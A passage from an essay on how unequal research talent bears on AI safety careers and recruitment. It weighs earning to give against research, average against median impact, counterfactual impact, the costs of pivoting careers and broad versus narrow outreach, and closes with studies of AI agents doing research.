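The claim fits bestselling authors better, and startup founders better still, since Daniel and Todd report that about three quarters of founders end up with nothing. But these are also results people actually achieved, and the gains are smaller when predictions are imperfect. If a test has a correlation of r with the logarithm of output, σ for predicted output is r times σ for actual output. For the physicists, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies actual citations by 2, but would multiply predicted citations by only 1.3 if the test had a correlation of 0.42, and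 by only 1.6 even with the older figure of 0.65.

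## What the argument means for ordinary contributors and for recruitment

A 19-year-old asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether to spend four years studying computer science or eight years studying both computer science and dentistry. The student wasn't very interested in dentistry but saw it as a way of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The student reasoned that if impact is very unequal, an average AI safety worker might achieve next to nothing compared with the most talented. The student therefore asked whether someone who turned out to be average would do more good as a dentist who donated an extra $80,000 a year.

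Whether an average worker should have chosen another career depends on what they would have contributed in that career, not on how much the best worker produces. At the invented institute, Jun produced 2 units in ten years and Amara produced 40. Whether Jun should have been a dentist depends on how those 2 units compare with ten years of a dentist's donations.

One reader replied that AI safety nonprofits usually spend more than $80,000 a year on each employee, so someone who fits such a job very well contributes more by working than by donating $80,000. But the nonprofit has to pay for the work. If an employee costs $150,000 a year and her work is worth $200,000, the organisation gains only $50,000. The same reader suggested a better test, asking organisations how much more they value a recent hire than the runner-up. Both candidates would earn about the same, so the salary cancels out.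 By this test, the hire does more good than the dentist if the organisation would give up at least $80,000 a year to have her instead of the runner-up.

Other readers disagreed widely. One, who had tried to calculate the value of working on AI safety, thought a donor would have to give about $5 million a year to match it. Another thought money was often scarcer than willing candidates, which favours donating. Several pointed out that dentistry would delay the student's first donations by four years, and that the most important period for AI safety might be over by then.

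### The average and the median

In a separate forum discussion, the person who made a table estimating the value of AI safety careers said that people who don't know how good they will be should think of themselves as a random draw from the people in the field. Their expected contribution is then the average, not the median.

Suppose a newcomer to the institute is equally likely to turn out like any of the ten researchers. The median result is 5.5 units, and she has a 70% chance of producing less than 10. But she has a 10% chance of producing 40, which adds 4 units to her expected output and brings it to 10. If donating from a career in dentistry were worth 8 units, she would choose dentistry if she went by the median, but research if she went by the average. The average is the better guide if she wants to do as much good as possible in expectation and can accept that she will probably do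 less.

Evidence about her own fit can change which career is better. If she learned only that she would never match Amara, her expected output would fall to 6.7 units, and dentistry would be the better choice.

She could also try a short research project before deciding. Suppose 80% of people who would finish in the top three do well on it, compared with 30% of the rest. A good result would raise her expected output to 14.4 units, and a bad one would lower it to 6.4. If she chose research after a good result and dentistry after a bad one, she could expect 10.9 units overall, compared with 10 if she skipped the project. So the project is worth doing if it reduces her output by less than 0.9 units.

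The average can still mislead her, because the ten researchers already have jobs. If she has a 30% chance of being hired and would otherwise become a dentist, she can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8, or 8.6 units, before accounting for the time and effort of applying. Places are hard to get. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

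The average person's share of the credit can also exceed what one more person adds. A critic of the table pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half as good a chance of preventing a catastrophe as 1,000. If the chances were 7% and 10%, the average researcher among the 1,000 would account for 0.01 percentage points, but the second 500 would add an average of only 0.006 each. Another reader doubted that anyone could know how returns change as the field grows. An organisation might solve a problem that no brilliant individual could solve alone, in which case later recruits could add more than earlier ones.

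### One post or a whole field

Much of the pessimism about ordinary contributors comes from applying a hiring manager's reasoning to a whole field. If a manager has one post and two candidates, one expected to produce 13 units of research and the other 7, the manager hires the first. But if the field has the money and supervisors to employ both, the second adds 7 units even though the first adds more.

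One forum reader calculated how many modest contributors would equal a few stars. Seven people who each multiply a project's value by 100 would together multiply it by 10¹⁴. It would take 338 people who each raise its value by 10% to match them, and the reader thought those people might be easier to find. Another reader objected that Apple's 300th employee would find it much harder to raise the share price by 10% than its fifth. The objection is strong because the result depends on every gain compounding. If all the contributions were added instead, matching the seven would take about 6,900 people, each adding 10% of the project's original value.

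When the number of posts is fixed, a new employee's counterfactual impact is the gap between her impact in the post and that of the person she displaces, plus the impact of whatever that person does instead. Dan MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, modelled this gap for applicants who don't know how good they are and employers who do. If applicants' potential impact follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, a successful applicant's impact exceeds that of the person she displaces by an amount equal to the average applicant's impact, however many people apply.

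With a heavy tail, the gap grows as more people apply. For a power law with exponent 2, four times as many applicants would double the gap. But each applicant's chance of getting a job would fall to a quarter of its previous level, so the expected benefit of applying would halve.

Someone who would be a weak researcher can also add a lot in another role. Suppose Amara spends half her time on administration and produces 20 units of research instead of 40. A colleague who took over the administration would add 20 units, even if she were slower at it than Amara and could have produced only 2 units of research herself. Economists call this comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least. But the colleague's counterfactual impact would be much smaller if many others could do the administration equally well.

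### Discouragement and false encouragement

Talk of exceptional talent can put people off. One person who had studied sociology at a mid-ranking university wrote on the forum about feeling "not smart enough" after nearly a year in the effective altruism movement, and said the feeling was new. To them, the movement seemed to want Oxford and Harvard graduates and have little room for anyone else. The most popular reply was encouraging, but another reader thought it made the situation even more intimidating because its author had written a report of more than 100 pages on the neuroscience of consciousness.

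Another forum writer criticised AI safety organisations and career coaches for looking for "genius". The writer argued that nobody has clear criteria for it, and that nerves or an unfamiliar way of talking can hide ability. People are also more likely to see men as brilliant. Most research advances in small steps, and even mistaken ideas can help others make a breakthrough.

A reader asked for examples of valuable AI safety research by people who were far from geniuses. The writer thought it would be unfair to judge colleagues that way and named nobody. That is understandable, but it leaves the claim without evidence from AI safety.

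A better reason for ordinary applicants not to rule themselves out is that early predictions are weak, even when they come from the best hiring tests. Attending an unremarkable university is therefore poor evidence that someone can't do the work. Readers who replied to the 19-year-old suggested low-commitment tests, such as taking an advanced machine learning course, doing a small project or volunteering. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky advises people to wait for an AI job that is a great fit, building skills elsewhere if necessary, rather than rush into one that is a mediocre fit.

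Encouragement can also do harm, especially to people with established careers. MacKinlay's example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who donates about a tenth of her income. She takes six months off without pay to look for an AI safety job. If she fails, she will have used up about $25,000 that she could have donated.

The attempt can still be worthwhile. In a simplified version of MacKinlay's model, Alice breaks even when

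applications per year × chance of success per application × value of success = yearly cost of trying

Suppose trying to move into AI safety costs someone $50,000 a year, she applies for two jobs a month, and success would be worth $100,000 more to her than staying in her old job. She breaks even if each application has a 2.1% chance of success, which gives her a 22% chance of finding a job within six months. So trying can be reasonable even if it fails almost four times in five. But MacKinlay warns that treating the applications as independent is probably too optimistic, because someone who is wrong for one job is likely to be wrong for similar ones.

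Applying may be reasonable for Alice but still bad for the field. If the number of posts is fixed, each extra applicant means one more failed search, and people who are searching donate less. In a later, heavy-tailed version of the model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals have reason to keep applying until there are about 178,000.

Those totals depend on invented inputs, and MacKinlay notes that replacing them would require data on success rates and applicants' abilities that nobody has. Career advisers therefore can't tell whether they are encouraging too many people or too few. People in Alice's position can reduce the risk by applying for a few jobs before they quit, and younger people usually have less to lose.

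### Whom to recruit

In MacKinlay's model, a heavier tail is a reason to encourage more people to apply, since the best of a large group may be far better than the best of a small one. One AI safety researcher has drawn the opposite conclusion, losing interest in recruiting lots of people and hoping for the best. The researcher used to think the field's early members were lucky to be right about AI progress when most academics were wrong, but now gives them much more credit for skill. The researcher wants to aim outreach at "the very best people" without softening the message, and argues that people who need a softer message or social proof seldom think clearly about AI risk.

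The two conclusions differ because employers in MacKinlay's model recognise outstanding people only once they have applied, whereas narrow outreach works only if recruiters can recognise them beforehand.

The success of the early members is weak evidence that recruiters can do so. The researcher admits to having needed a lot of social proof before joining, and suggests that the founders may also have benefited from an unusual period in blogging. Another participant in the discussion noted that about a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university, which suggests that people often join because their friends do.

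Another reply was that finding the best people is expensive and error-prone. Unless good explanations of AI risk circulate widely, even very capable people may never come across them, and those who lack confidence may let badly informed people talk them out of their views. An organiser of AI safety programmes similarly said elsewhere that talented people often stay away because they feel like impostors. But recruiting widely can turn up few suitable people. The person who called the search error-prone hosted about 60 people at retreats in 2022 and 2023, was able to judge how well at least half of them understood the central ideas of AI alignment, and found that only two met the standard they had set.

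Whether to recruit widely depends on how much time and money each contact takes. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 students would become outstanding researchers, and a filter that selects 50 students catches five of them, or one for every 10 students contacted. Finding the other five means contacting the remaining 950, or 190 for each one. That may be worthwhile for an online essay, which costs almost nothing per extra reader, but not for mentoring that takes months. Even good early signals, such as Olympiad medals, miss many people who would become outstanding researchers.

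Recruiting the best people is also different from recruiting at the most famous universities. One forum reader noted that the University of Texas at Austin has 41,000 undergraduates and Harvard has 7,000. If a tenth of Austin's students and half of Harvard's met some standard, Austin would have 4,100 such students and Harvard 3,500. The Austin students would be harder to find, which is one reason to let people identify themselves through open courses and small projects. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* argued that a field that needs to grow quickly should look beyond hiring the top 1% of applicants. The commenter suggested joint recruitment, shared lists of pre-qualified candidates and low-commitment ways for employers and applicants to try each other out.

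Others think AI safety selects for the wrong talent. In 2025, a former participant in a selective fellowship for school students argued that the field's training was designed too much around researchers. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, the critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Those three each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest when 25 leaders in effective altruism were surveyed about which skills were most valuable to recruit.

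The critic worried mainly that research fellowships have become the usual way into jobs outside research. A fellowship that takes the top 5% in research would reject someone at the 94th percentile, even if she was at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy. If research and advocacy skills were unrelated, such a fellowship would exclude 95% of the best advocates. The skills probably overlap, so it would exclude fewer of them.

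An experienced hiring manager replied that the field already puts a lot of effort into training people for policy, and that nobody knows how to teach leadership and strategy well. This person would hire a researcher who had moved into management over a professional manager with a business degree, because researchers can learn to manage, but the hiring manager couldn't teach someone with a business degree enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught technical skills to non-technical staff, all of whom dropped out.

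These replies are convincing when applied to people who manage research, but much less so for press officers, event organisers or accountants. Another obstacle is that organisations are reluctant to train beginners in operations, because mistakes there can do serious damage, while a beginner's poor research mostly wastes a mentor's time.

All of this assumes that human research skill will stay scarce, which is no longer certain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each of a set of AI research tasks, but it didn't test who was better at choosing problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers on seven measurable alignment failures, such as deception. The agents'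 best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, but only the agents could test and revise their ideas. Neither study measured how much researchers' output differs over their careers. If AI takes over more of the experiments, the people who achieve most may be those who are best at choosing problems, and they may not be the people who stand out today.
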